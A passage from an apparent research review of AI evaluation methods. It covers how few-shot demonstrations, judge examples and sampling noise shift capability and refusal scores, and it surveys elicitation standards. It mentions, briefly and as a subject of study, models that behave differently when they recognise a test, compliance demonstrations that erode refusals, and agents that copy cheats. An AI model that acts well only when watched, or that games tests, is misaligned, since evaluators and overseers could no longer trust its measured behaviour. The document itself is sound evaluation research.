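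**Learning the task.** A gain in *c* is harder to interpret. The five-level reviews are a mild case, because DeepSeek-R1 could already understand a review and learned from the examples where the boundaries between levels lay. Zhang and colleagues tested an extreme case, in which the prompt contained a reworded version of the test problem and a solution that used the same method. Accuracy rose substantially, but the prompt had supplied the method. By the definition Greenblatt and colleagues proposed for password-locked models, such a prompt provides no evidence of which capabilities the model already had.

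Researchers have tried to show more directly that examples activate existing abilities. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *ELICIT*, ran a model on prompts with sixteen examples and saved its internal state at the last token as a *task vector*, a list of numbers for each layer. They then gave the model a new question without examples and added the vector to its internal state at one layer:

$$\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + 2\theta_\ell$$

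Here *h* is the model's normal state at layer ℓ and θ is the saved vector for that layer. Across 20 tasks and four models, the method outperformed prompts without examples by an average of 11.4%. The model had no access to the solved examples while answering, so the gain can't have come from copying their steps. This supports the idea that the model already had the ability.

But the vector may carry the format as well as the task. With vectors for mathematics, one model's average on mathematics tasks rose from 2.6% to 21.3%. The original score was so low that most of the answers may have been unusable. If so, much of the increase would be a gain in *f*, and the experiment wouldn't show that the vector improved the model's mathematics. In either case, the model would already have had the capability.

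For some risks, it matters little whether the model had the capability before it saw the examples. If an attacker can easily find three good examples, the score with those examples is the relevant one. A score that depends on examples from a leading expert is less relevant to what a novice could do with the model, but it still helps assess what an expert could do.

### Tests in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity

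Dangerous-capability tests include both multiple-choice exams and long tasks for agents. The comparisons above come mostly from mathematics, puzzles and everyday text, so their numbers don't transfer directly to these tests. The auditing game provides closer evidence. There, fine-tuning on one worked transcript raised the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B's hacking score by 7 points. A gain that large could move a model across a safety threshold, but it was a best-case result from training, so three transcripts in the prompt might do less.

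Refusal complicates these tests much more than it complicates mathematics tests. The refusal experiments showed that examples of answered harmful requests can make a model more willing to answer the next one, while harmless exchanges can make it more cautious. Solved examples from a harmless part of biology could therefore teach the model the format but still lower its score on dangerous questions.

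Instructions taken from older benchmarks may cause refusals too. Anthropic warns that several current models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, may decline a prompt that asks them to write out their reasoning, and many few-shot prompts for science questions ask for this. Since Claude 4.6, Anthropic's models have also stopped accepting *prefills*, partial answers that the model must continue. Developers had used them partly to get around unnecessary refusals. Evaluators can still place complete examples in earlier assistant turns.

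An evaluator can separate the reasons for a gain by changing one thing at a time:

| Comparison | What a higher score would mean |
|---|---|
| The same replies, scored by software and then by a careful reader | The software missed correct answers |
| A plain prompt, then one with a precise format instruction | The model knew the answers but not the format |
| The format instruction, then solved examples from a harmless subject | The examples conveyed the format better, or changed the refusal rate |
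| Harmless examples, then solved examples from the tested subject | The examples taught the task, or reduced refusals |

The evaluator needs to count refusals separately in every condition, because the last two comparisons can raise or lower the refusal rate. The harmless and dangerous examples should be about the same length, since long prompts can lower accuracy by themselves. For an agent, the last comparison should use trajectories from targets that are not in the test. Otherwise, a higher score may show only that the agent copied a working exploit.

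If none of these changes raises the score, a lack of examples probably wasn't limiting the model. The evaluator should then keep the highest score, as in other capability tests, even if it came from a prompt without examples. Older benchmarks typically gave every model the same five examples, and keeping the highest score instead can make results harder to compare across laboratories. Running the standard prompt as well would preserve the comparison but require one more set of runs.

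## Automated judges and the balance of their own examples

Many of the scores in earlier sections are verdicts from automated judges, which evaluators use because people can't label enough replies. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), for instance, uses about 14.3 million verdicts.

Some judges also receive examples. The judge in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) receives six scored answers, some honest, some deceptive and some mistaken. The deception judge in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) receives examples of lies when available. If judges have the majority-label bias that Zhao and colleagues found in classifiers, these examples could change a model's score even if its answers stayed the same.

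### The same answers with different example verdicts

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested this with questions about short videos. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B answered the questions. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, compared each answer with a reference answer and gave whichever verdict had the higher probability, "Yes" (accept) or "No" (reject). The judge's prompt contained four examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a model's answer and a verdict.

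For the main comparison, Ahmad and colleagues kept 200 answers from each of two datasets fixed and changed only the examples. Two people labelled the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements. This human consensus accepted 56.5% of the answers on NExT-QA and 63.5% on MSVD-QA. The table shows the judge's acceptance rate, with its false acceptances and false rejections in brackets:

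| Share of "yes" examples | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 58.0% (33, 30) | 64.0% (31, 30) |
| 50%, one set | 55.5% (40, 42) | 61.5% (35, 39) |
| 50%, another set | 55.0% (33, 36) | 66.0% (32, 27) |
| 75% | 86.0% (66, 7) | 83.0% (52, 13) |

Each false acceptance adds one answer to the judge's total and each false rejection removes one. With 75% "yes" examples, the judge's rate on NExT-QA therefore exceeded the human rate by

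$$\frac{66 - 7}{200} = 29.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

The same calculation gives 19.5 points for MSVD-QA. With the other three sets, the judge's rate was within 2.5 points of the human rate on both datasets.

With the first balanced set, the judge's overall rate was close to the right one because its errors cancelled out. It still misjudged 82 of the 200 NExT-QA answers (41%), more than the 73 it misjudged with the skewed set.

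### Why the effect went only one way

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends towards acceptance. Extra "yes" examples strengthen this tendency and change many borderline answers to "yes", while extra "no" examples must first overcome it.

Other judges do show such a bias toward acceptance. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on students' programs. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The error counts for the skewed set on NExT-QA imply that the judge similarly accepted 94% of the good answers and rejected 24% of the bad ones.

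But the counts for the balanced sets don't fit the explanation well. With those examples, the judge accepted slightly fewer NExT-QA answers than the humans did, and its two kinds of error were about equally common, so it showed little sign of a bias toward "yes" that "no" examples would have to overcome. Ahmad and colleagues didn't record the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", which would have shown how much each set influenced the judge.

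The direction of any lean also varies between models. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges on both a question and its negation, such as whether a text was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. Llama judges leaned towards "yes" (Llama-3.1-8B by about 2 points), while OpenAI's models leaned towards "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that models leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement. If the proposed explanation is right, a judge that leans towards "no" might be more sensitive to examples answered "no".

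### Five draws and one skewed set

Ahmad and colleagues also tested prompts with a single example, using five draws and the full NExT-QA test set. Without an example, the judge accepted 55.11% of the answers. With one, it accepted between 53.06% and 71.20%, depending on the draw, a range of 18 points. An evaluator who happened to use the draw with the highest rate would have reported a gain of 16.09 points.

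The average gain was only 5.88 points. The standard deviation across the five draws was 6.81, which gives a standard error of 6.81/√5 = 3.05. The average is 1.93 standard errors above zero, which is not significant with so few draws (*p* = 0.126).

The answering model saw the examples too, so this variation doesn't come from the judge alone. One result seems to contradict the claim that examples can only inflate scores. In an MSVD-QA draw whose example had a "no" verdict, the score was 65.0%, compared with 77.7% without an example. Here too, either the judge became stricter or the answers became worse.

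The main result also calls for caution because scores vary between draws and only one set had 75% "yes" examples. Chance differences between sets seem too small to explain the result. In the full NExT-QA test, the other four sets of four examples gave scores within 4.2 points of each other, while the 75% "yes" set scored 24 points above the highest of them. That set clearly affected the judge, but the balance of verdicts may not be the only reason.

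The skewed set also had more questions about the timing of events and fewer about their causes. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this can't explain the jump, because scores differed by no more than about 9 points across question types. But those scores are for the test questions, and the type of example could still affect the judge. The order of the examples or one unusually generous verdict might also have contributed. The second dataset doesn't rule out these explanations because it used the same example sets.

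### Judges of refusal, harm and deception

The closest test on a safety task is in *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), which compared judges of refusal with human labels. The table shows their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

| Judge | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.72 | 0.74 |
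| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.54 | −0.55 |

Examples helped the larger judges a little and made the small ones almost useless. Xie and colleagues attribute the abnormally low scores to judges that refused to give a verdict because the request was unsafe, which counted as disagreement. Results from the base versions of Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which reached 0.71 and 0.64 with examples, fit this explanation.

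For a small chat model, refusing to judge may be a bigger problem than label balance. Xie and colleagues didn't vary the balance. They took the examples from human-labelled replies to the same request, and about 70% of all their labelled replies were refusals. The share of refusals probably differed between requests, so any label bias would have been stronger on some topics than others.

Unbalanced examples may have little effect on safety judges because the judges already apply a firm definition of harm. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges altered definitions of safety. On one dataset, the new definitions should have changed over 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. When the labels were "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", the judges followed the new definitions more than twice as well. Neutral labels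 might also make a judge more sensitive to the balance of its examples, although Alloula and colleagues didn't test this.

Even a strong judge's verdicts on contested cases can depend on how its prompt is written. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge with twelve prompts that shared a definition of harm but differed in wording and structure. On the same replies from DeepSeek V3, the harm rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 points, while no other category varied by more than 5.4 points. Zhang had no human labels, so it's unclear which prompt was most accurate.

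Judges' verdicts on deception also vary with their instructions. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), one model's deception rate was 23.5% with one judge prompt and 30.0% with another that used a stricter definition.

None of these studies varied the share of "yes" examples given to a safety judge, so it is unknown whether the result from video questions applies to safety judges. An effect seems most likely for small judges and borderline replies. The effect might not favour "yes", since Hwang and colleagues found that judges leaned towards "no" on jailbreak and truthfulness questions. The judge that Liu and colleagues used for broad misalignment also erred mostly by missing harmful answers.

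### Which verdict counts as "yes"

A judge that leans towards "yes" can make a model look more dangerous or safer, depending on what the judge is asked. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) uses both kinds of question. One of its judges answers "yes" when a reply gives harmful help, while another marks a refusal of a harmful request as correct.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and that skewed examples make an otherwise perfect judge turn 20% of its "no" verdicts into "yes":

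| Question to the judge | Correct "yes" verdicts | False "yes" verdicts | Reported harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this reply harmful? | 100 | 180 | 28% |
| Is this reply safe? | 900 | 20 | 8% |

The true harm rate is 10%. The same bias makes the measured rate nearly three times as high under one question and a fifth lower under the other. The distortion is larger under the first question because most replies are safe, so the judge has many more chances to get a correct "no" verdict wrong.

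If "yes" means that the model refused, a judge biased toward "yes" makes the model look safer on harmful requests and more prone to over-refusal on harmless ones. An evaluator might then conclude that a new model had become more cautious, even though only the judge's examples had changed.

### Balancing, repeating and correcting the verdicts

The simplest way to avoid bias from examples may be to leave them out when the judge is a strong model. In *SORRY-Bench*, examples improved GPT-4o's agreement by less than 0.01, which is little benefit for the risk of bias.

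If an automated judge needs examples, they should be split equally between the two verdicts. Ahmad and colleagues point out that people tend to choose good answers as illustrations, which skews the set towards acceptance. A deception judge given only examples of lies has the opposite problem if "yes" means deceptive, because every example is then labelled "yes". The evaluator should also vary which verdict comes last, because recency bias can tilt the judge towards it.

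Ahmad and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over at least four draws of examples, along with a result without examples. Each draw should be balanced, since averaging won't remove a bias that all the draws share. A majority vote among copies of one judge has the same weakness. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the errors of identical Qwen3 judges correlated at 0.94 to 0.97.

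Jain and colleagues had more success with a *minority veto*, which rejected an answer if at least four of the 14 judges rejected it. After they repaired missing verdicts, the largest error in a model's score was 2.8 points with the veto, compared with 4.8 with a majority vote. The veto suits judges that accept too many answers, but it would increase the error if the judges already rejected too many.

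Another option is to correct the judge's bias statistically. Contextual calibration would suit a judge with only two possible verdicts, but Ahmad and colleagues didn't test it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, instead correct the final rate using a sample of human labels:

$$\theta = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Here *p* is the judge's "yes" rate, *s* is the share of true "yes" cases it labels "yes", *c* is the share of true "no" cases it labels "no", and θ is the corrected rate. For the skewed set on NExT-QA, *p* is 0.860, *s* is 0.938 and *c* is 0.241, so θ is 56.5%. This equals the human rate because *s* and *c* come from the same 200 answers.

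On new answers, the correction can magnify small errors. The denominator for the skewed set is 0.179, so an error of one point in *p* becomes 5.6 points in θ. With this set, the judge accepted 82.2% of answers in the full NExT-QA test, 3.8 points less than in the sample, but the same correction gives an accuracy of 35%, 21 points lower than in the sample. The same error in *p* would become 2.8 points with the 25% set and 5.9 with the first balanced set. Balanced examples therefore don't guarantee a reliable correction, which depends on how well the judge distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

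The error rates depend on both the judge and its examples, so changing the examples requires measuring the error rates again. They can also differ between the models being judged. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions using the same judge and found that the correction's denominator was 0.09 for one and 0.38 for the other. Using one model's error rates to correct both can reverse which appears better.

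The number of human labels needed is manageable for a good judge. In an example by Lee and colleagues, where *s* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.7, about 200 labels give a 95% interval less than 10 points wide if the judge has scored a very large number of answers. Human checks can also show that a judge is already accurate enough. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed closely with a human on 185 replies, with a kappa of 0.86 for harm and 0.91 for refusal. The deception judge in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) flagged 89% of the answers that people labeled deceptive, and 94% of the answers it flagged had that label.

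A judge that agrees well with humans on one kind of harm may agree less well on another. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges were generally poor at identifying unsafe financial advice and better at recognising violent content. The human sample should therefore cover each category in the test, and the evaluator should count false "yes" and false "no" verdicts separately for each category.

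## Estimating a score that does not depend on one set of examples

Averaging a score over several demonstration sets makes it less dependent on any one of them. But the average is useful only if it estimates what the evaluator wants to know, which differs between capability and propensity tests.

### Three targets

Write *S*(*M*, *d*) for the score of model *M* in context *d*, which is either an ordered demonstration set or no demonstrations at all. An evaluator might want any of these quantities:

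$$C = \max_{d \in E} S(M,d) \qquad R = \sum_{d} q(d)\,S(M,d) \qquad W = \min_{d \in P} S(M,d)$$

The target for a capability test is *C*, the model's best score in any context in *E*. *E* is the set of contexts that an evaluator could find with reasonable effort, for example, within a fixed number of hours.

*R* is the quantity to estimate in a propensity test. The weight *q*(*d*) is how often context *d* occurs in use, so *R* is the expected rate across all contexts in use. *W* is the rate in the worst plausible context, where *P* includes only contexts that someone could realistically produce. *W* is the minimum over *P* for a refusal rate and the maximum for a rate of harmful answers.

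In the earlier example, a model refuses 98% of harmful requests with an empty prompt and 60% after 64 demonstrations of compliance. If one harmful request in a thousand follows such demonstrations and the rest come with an empty prompt, *R* is 97.96% and *W* is 60%. The unweighted average of the two results, 79%, is a poor estimate of either.

The idea of choosing a summary score to suit its purpose goes back to *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024), which tested 20 models on thousands of rewordings of task instructions. It recommends the maximum score across rewordings for developers building a product around one fixed prompt, and the average for developers presenting a new model. On a rhyming task, two models scored 0.74 with their best instruction but averaged 0.17 and 0.15. The paper did not study few-shot examples, but the same distinction applies to them.

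Their average gives every wording equal weight. Equal weights are reasonable for interchangeable sets, such as random draws of five solved chemistry questions, but a propensity estimate needs weights based on actual use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues got such weights by sampling real ChatGPT conversations and having a new model rewrite the last reply. The earlier turns stay in the prompt, so any demonstrations in them appear about as often as they do in use.

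OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that predicted rates of misbehaviour had a median error of a factor of 1.5 over several GPT-5 releases. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, which Williams and colleagues attribute mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product. Overall, the method was no better for GPT-5.4 than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

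This approach can't estimate *W*, because random draws rarely include the worst contexts. If 1% of plausible contexts are dangerous, five random draws have about a 5% chance of including one. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages and doesn't replace adversarial testing. The evaluator has to search for the worst contexts deliberately and report the result separately.

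### An invented example with five sets

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on the same 500 harmful requests with five randomly drawn demonstration sets. In this invented example, the refusal rates are 62%, 71%, 80%, 84% and 88%, with a mean of 77%.

One way to calculate the margin of error is to treat the result as 77% of 500 independent requests:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.77 \times 0.23}{500}} = 3.7 \text{ percentage points}$$

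This margin covers the choice of requests but ignores the choice of examples. To include the examples, the evaluator should treat the five rates as a sample of five. Their standard deviation is 10.5 points, so the margin is

$$2.78 \times \frac{10.5}{\sqrt{5}} = 13 \text{ percentage points}$$

The multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96 because five values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The 95% interval for the mean is now 64% to 90%, compared with about 73% to 81% before.

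More requests would hardly help. With *m* sets and *n* requests, the variance of the average is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_D^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_X^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{DX}^2}{mn}$$

Here σ_D² is the variance between demonstration sets and σ_X² is the variance between requests. The last term covers random variation in the model's answers and differences in how much a set affects each request. Increasing *n* from 500 to 5,000 would cut the first margin from 3.7 points to 1.2, but the second would stay near 13 because the σ_D² term doesn't depend on *n*.

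The result from a single new set could also fall well outside the margin for the mean. If the rates are roughly normally distributed, a sixth set could plausibly give any refusal rate from 45% to 100%. These calculations assume that the evaluator drew the sets at random from a defined pool. If someone picked the five sets by hand, the 13-point margin has no clear meaning.

### Varying selection, order and balance separately

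The five sets in the example might differ in selection, order and label balance at once, so the spread in their scores doesn't show which feature caused it. A *crossed design* tests every combination of features.

An evaluator could choose five groups of eight harmful requests and write both an answer and a refusal for each request. The evaluator can then present each group with two, four or six requests answered and the rest refused, placing the answered ones first or last. This makes 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 demonstration sets and lets the evaluator change the balance of answers and refusals without changing the requests.

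The effect of order is the average difference within the 15 pairs of sets that differ only in order. The evaluator can also use the design to detect *interactions*, where the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, order might matter a lot in balanced sets but hardly at all in sets with only two answered requests. Testing 500 requests with all 30 sets takes 15,000 responses. If that is too many, the evaluator can pair each request with a random few of the sets and still estimate the main effects.

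Crossing factors can reveal a source of variation that the evaluator would otherwise have mistaken for another. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), six models wrote replies in real coding conversations, and the same six then judged whether each conversation was a test. The identity of the writer explained 11.25% of the variance in the verdicts, although every conversation came from real use. All six judges found Claude Opus 4.5's conversations the most like real use. If each model had judged only its own replies, the evaluator could not have separated the effect of the writer from differences between judges. It is therefore also worth varying who writes the example replies, especially since Vaid's agents copied cheats by other agents more often than cheats by the experimenters.

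The design also needs two comparison conditions outside the grid. One is a zero-shot prompt, which has no order or balance to vary. The other uses neutral examples that have the same number of turns and about the same length as the real ones but don't show the behaviour under study.

Suppose the refusal rate is 90% with no examples, 94% after neutral examples of the same length as the demonstrations, and 77% after the demonstrations. The demonstrations lower refusal by 13 points compared with no examples and by 17 points compared with neutral examples. The 17-point difference is the better estimate of the effect of their content, because the neutral examples match them in length.

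### Choosing the best set on one group of questions and scoring it on another

Trying many demonstration sets and reporting the highest result overstates performance on a capability test, even though the evaluator wants the best score. The best-case gains in the auditing game overstate performance in the same way.

Suppose 20 demonstration sets all have a true accuracy of 60%, and the evaluator tests each on a different random sample of 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 4.9 points. The highest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so an evaluator who reports the highest score would typically report about 69%, even though that set is no better than the others.

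The remedy is to choose the set on *development questions* and report its score on new *test questions*. In this example, the chosen set would score about 60% on the new questions. If some sets really are better, most of the gain will remain on the new questions. Mizrahi and colleagues give the same advice for choosing instructions, but they followed it only partly in their own search for the best one. They narrowed about 175 candidates to ten on small groups of questions, then chose the winner on the same questions they used for its final score.

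Li and colleagues applied the remedy to a capability test of whether models can recognise evaluations. They had 20 versions of the question and searched for the best combination of up to five for each model. There were 21,699 possible combinations, enough for some to look good by chance. They chose the combination on 20% of the transcripts and checked it on others. Once the combinations included at least three or four versions, they did at least as well as a fixed set from earlier work for three of four models and about the same for the fourth, so the gain did not come only from choosing the highest score.

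The ranking of example sets can also be unstable. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changed between evaluation conditions, especially when the evaluation budget was small. It recommends choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the average score minus an allowance for uncertainty. This favours a prompt that has reliably scored 70% over one that scored 72% on a few questions.

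Two further precautions follow from the definition of *C*. The evaluator should give every model the same search budget, because the best of 20 sets is likely to score better than the best of two. The candidates should also include the zero-shot prompt, which was often the best option for recent models.

If an evaluator searches for the worst context and several are equally bad, the one with the lowest measured refusal rate will look worse than it really is. The evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the context on development requests and measuring its refusal rate again on new ones.

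### Example variation and sampling noise

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt, because most systems choose each word at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is, and a *seed* fixes the sequence of random numbers. Before attributing a difference in scores to the examples, an evaluator needs to know how much scores vary when the examples stay the same.

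Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how consistently four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters responded to 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. An automated judge labelled each reply as refusing, partly complying or complying. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests.

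An overall refusal rate is more stable than these figures suggest, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancel out in the average. At temperature 1, the highest tested, about 94% of the replies to a request had that request's most common label. If a model gave some other label 6% of the time on every request, its refusal rate over 500 requests would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about one percentage point.

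The invented sets above varied by ten times as much. In real tests the difference can be much smaller. In *Order Matters*, for example, changing the examples produced a standard deviation of 2.25 points in accuracy. Adding requests reduces random variation but not the variation between demonstration sets. With only 30 requests, random variation at the same 6% rate would have a standard deviation of over four points. *Beyond the Singular* (2025), which collected 50 answers per question, likewise found that scores based on few answers were least reliable on small datasets.

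The most direct way to separate the effect of the examples from random variation between runs is to run each demonstration set at least twice with different seeds. If repeated runs of one set vary by one point and different sets vary by ten, the examples explain nearly all of the spread. The evaluator should also have the judge score some identical replies more than once. For one of Larsen's models, the label changed between seeds on 81 requests even at temperature 0, which should remove the randomness. On at least nine of those requests, the model's five replies were identical, so the judge alone caused the change.

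Larsen recommends at least three replies per request, based on how often the majority label from a few replies matches the majority label from all 20. For Llama-3.1-8B, a single reply matched 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three matched 95.1% of the time. These percentages are somewhat too high because the replies in the small sample are also among the 20.

A majority label is also the wrong target for measuring propensity, because it hides the risk from repeated attempts, which an average over all the replies reflects. If a model answers a harmful request 9 times out of 20, the majority label is "refused", but an attacker who can try again will soon succeed. In cases where a model complied at least once, the median expected number of attempts before the first compliance was two.

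### Whether the examples reveal that a test is under way

Demonstrations might also change a score by making the prompt look more like a test, if the model behaves differently when it detects one. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* rewrote test prompts to look more like ordinary use. Deceptive answers fell by about 25% and refusals rose by about 13%, so the original prompts had made the models look worse than they did in more realistic ones. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would instead look better in tests than in ordinary use.

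Recent models are fairly good at telling test transcripts from real ones. Li and colleagues measured this in 12 models as the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each commercial developer did best.

Format seems to be an important cue for recognizing a test. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The model's reasoning often mentioned exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py.

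Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, looked at the reasons that smaller models gave. Below 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or artificial-looking details. Near 12 billion, the share fell to about 60%, and the models more often mentioned a known benchmark or the purpose of the question. Removing obvious formatting may therefore hide a test from a small model but not from a large one, although the reasons models state can differ from the real ones.

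A crossed design also helps when training probes. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary requests. The probe classified 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests when they were rewritten as benchmark items, while a formal tone had almost no effect. Training the probe on both kinds of prompt in both formats reduced the error to 7.2%. The original probe had mostly learned to recognise the layout, so its results were weak evidence of evaluation awareness.

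None of these studies varied the demonstrations. A block of uniformly formatted questions and answers could plausibly make a prompt look more like a benchmark, while a few ordinary exchanges could make it look more like a real conversation. The effect probably depends on the examples, and an evaluator can measure it directly:

1. Collect transcripts of the same requests with no examples, neutral examples and the real demonstrations. Add real conversations for comparison.
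2. In a fresh session, ask the tested model whether each transcript comes from a test, using several wordings.
3. Compare the share it classifies as tests in each condition.

The same model should write all the final replies, given how much the writer affected the verdicts in *EvalDetectBench*. If the model classifies 40% of zero-shot transcripts as tests and 70% of transcripts with demonstrations, part of any change in refusal may come from the model recognising the test. The evaluator can then rewrite the examples to look more like ordinary use, keeping their content and balance, and run the test again. The rerun is necessary because a model that can recognise a test when asked might not do so during the task, or might not change its behaviour if it did.

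### What a few draws cost

The obvious objection is that testing five demonstration sets costs five times as much as testing one. That is true only if every set runs on every request. An evaluator can instead divide the same requests among the sets. The table uses the variation from the invented example and keeps the total at 500 responses:

| Design | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|
| One set for all 500 requests | 10.5 points |
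| Five sets, 100 requests each | 5.0 points |
| Ten sets, 50 requests each | 3.7 points |
| A new set for every request | 1.9 points |

Dividing the requests among five sets of examples halves the error without adding any responses. Drawing a new set for every request reduces the error further. It also makes the simple 3.7-point margin correct, because each response includes an independent draw of the examples. Mizrahi and colleagues used a similar method to save money on OpenAI's models, choosing a random wording for each question.

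Using a new set of examples for every request shows the evaluator the average refusal rate, but not whether some sets push it down to 62%. A few fixed sets are therefore a better start when nobody knows how sensitive the model is to the choice of examples.

The number of sets needed depends on how much the score varies across the first few. With a standard deviation of 10.5 points and every set run on all the requests, the margin is 26 points for three sets, 13 for five and 7.5 for ten. If the standard deviation is 2.25 points, as in *Order Matters*, five sets give a margin of 2.8 points. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) recommends adding sets until the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out. The evaluator should set a minimum number of sets in advance, because two or three can give similar scores by chance.

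*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) ran a reference model on 100 versions of each prompt to estimate how many versions are needed for an error of at most one point with 90% probability. A stable model with a standard deviation of 2.25 points needs about 14 versions, which is practical, but the invented model would need about 300. A smaller model may help with planning. Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many versions as Llama-3.3-70B, so the number for the smaller model was a safe upper limit for the larger one. This may not hold for refusal, because demonstrations strongly affected refusal in some models and barely changed it in others.

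In that study, testing five large models on three benchmarks cost only $60 to $420 per model. All the prompts contained five examples, and for one benchmark Lior and colleagues varied which examples appeared and in what order. They varied the instructions and test questions at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much of the variation came from the examples.

Statistical models can reduce the computation further by using results from some prompts and questions to predict the rest. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) accurately estimated the spread of scores over 100 prompt templates using the same amount of computation as two ordinary evaluations. It tested templates on capability benchmarks, so evaluators would need to check that the method works for demonstration sets and refusal before relying on it.

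Long agent tasks still take a lot of compute, but comparing two models may require fewer draws than scoring either one exactly. Suppose a second model takes the invented test with the same five sets and refuses 66%, 74%, 85%, 86% and 93% of the requests. Each model's average has a margin of about 13 points, so the two intervals overlap almost completely. But the second model's refusal rate is 2 to 5 points higher with every set. The average difference on these requests is 3.8 points, with a margin of only 1.6.

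Pairing works well here because both models respond to the sets in much the same way. If a set that helps one model harms the other, as Lu, Bartolo and colleagues found for the order of film reviews, the difference between the models' scores will vary widely from set to set. Five sets are then too few to rank the models, and a test with one set could have favoured either of them.

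## What elicitation standards require about examples

Published standards for testing AI models contain general rules on prompts, repeated runs and separate test questions, but several of the most detailed ones have no rule about demonstrations. Evaluators have to work out how the general rules apply to demonstrations. This is fairly easy for capability tests but much harder for propensity tests, which most of these standards don't cover.

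### Who wrote the standards and whom they bind

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has the strongest legal backing. Signing it is voluntary, but following it is one way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. An appendix to the Code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026).

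The requirements of internal validity, external validity and reproducibility all apply to demonstrations. A result lacks internal validity if the evaluator attributes it to the model when an unbalanced set of examples caused it. It lacks external validity if the examples are unlike anything the model will receive in use. Others can reproduce a few-shot score only if they have the examples, or at least the pool they were drawn from and the rule for drawing them.

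The other documents are voluntary:

- METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published guidelines for capability elicitation in March 2024. METR (2024) describes its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", and METR's *autonomy evals guide* presents the whole collection as an early draft, version 0.1.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote a checklist to standardise its own experiments and then made it public. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises the checklist.
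- Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes emerging practice among the developers that belong to this industry body.
- McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks after consulting 23 experts. STREAM covers how developers report a test, not how well they run it.
- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft on benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a paper from November, still cites the initial draft.

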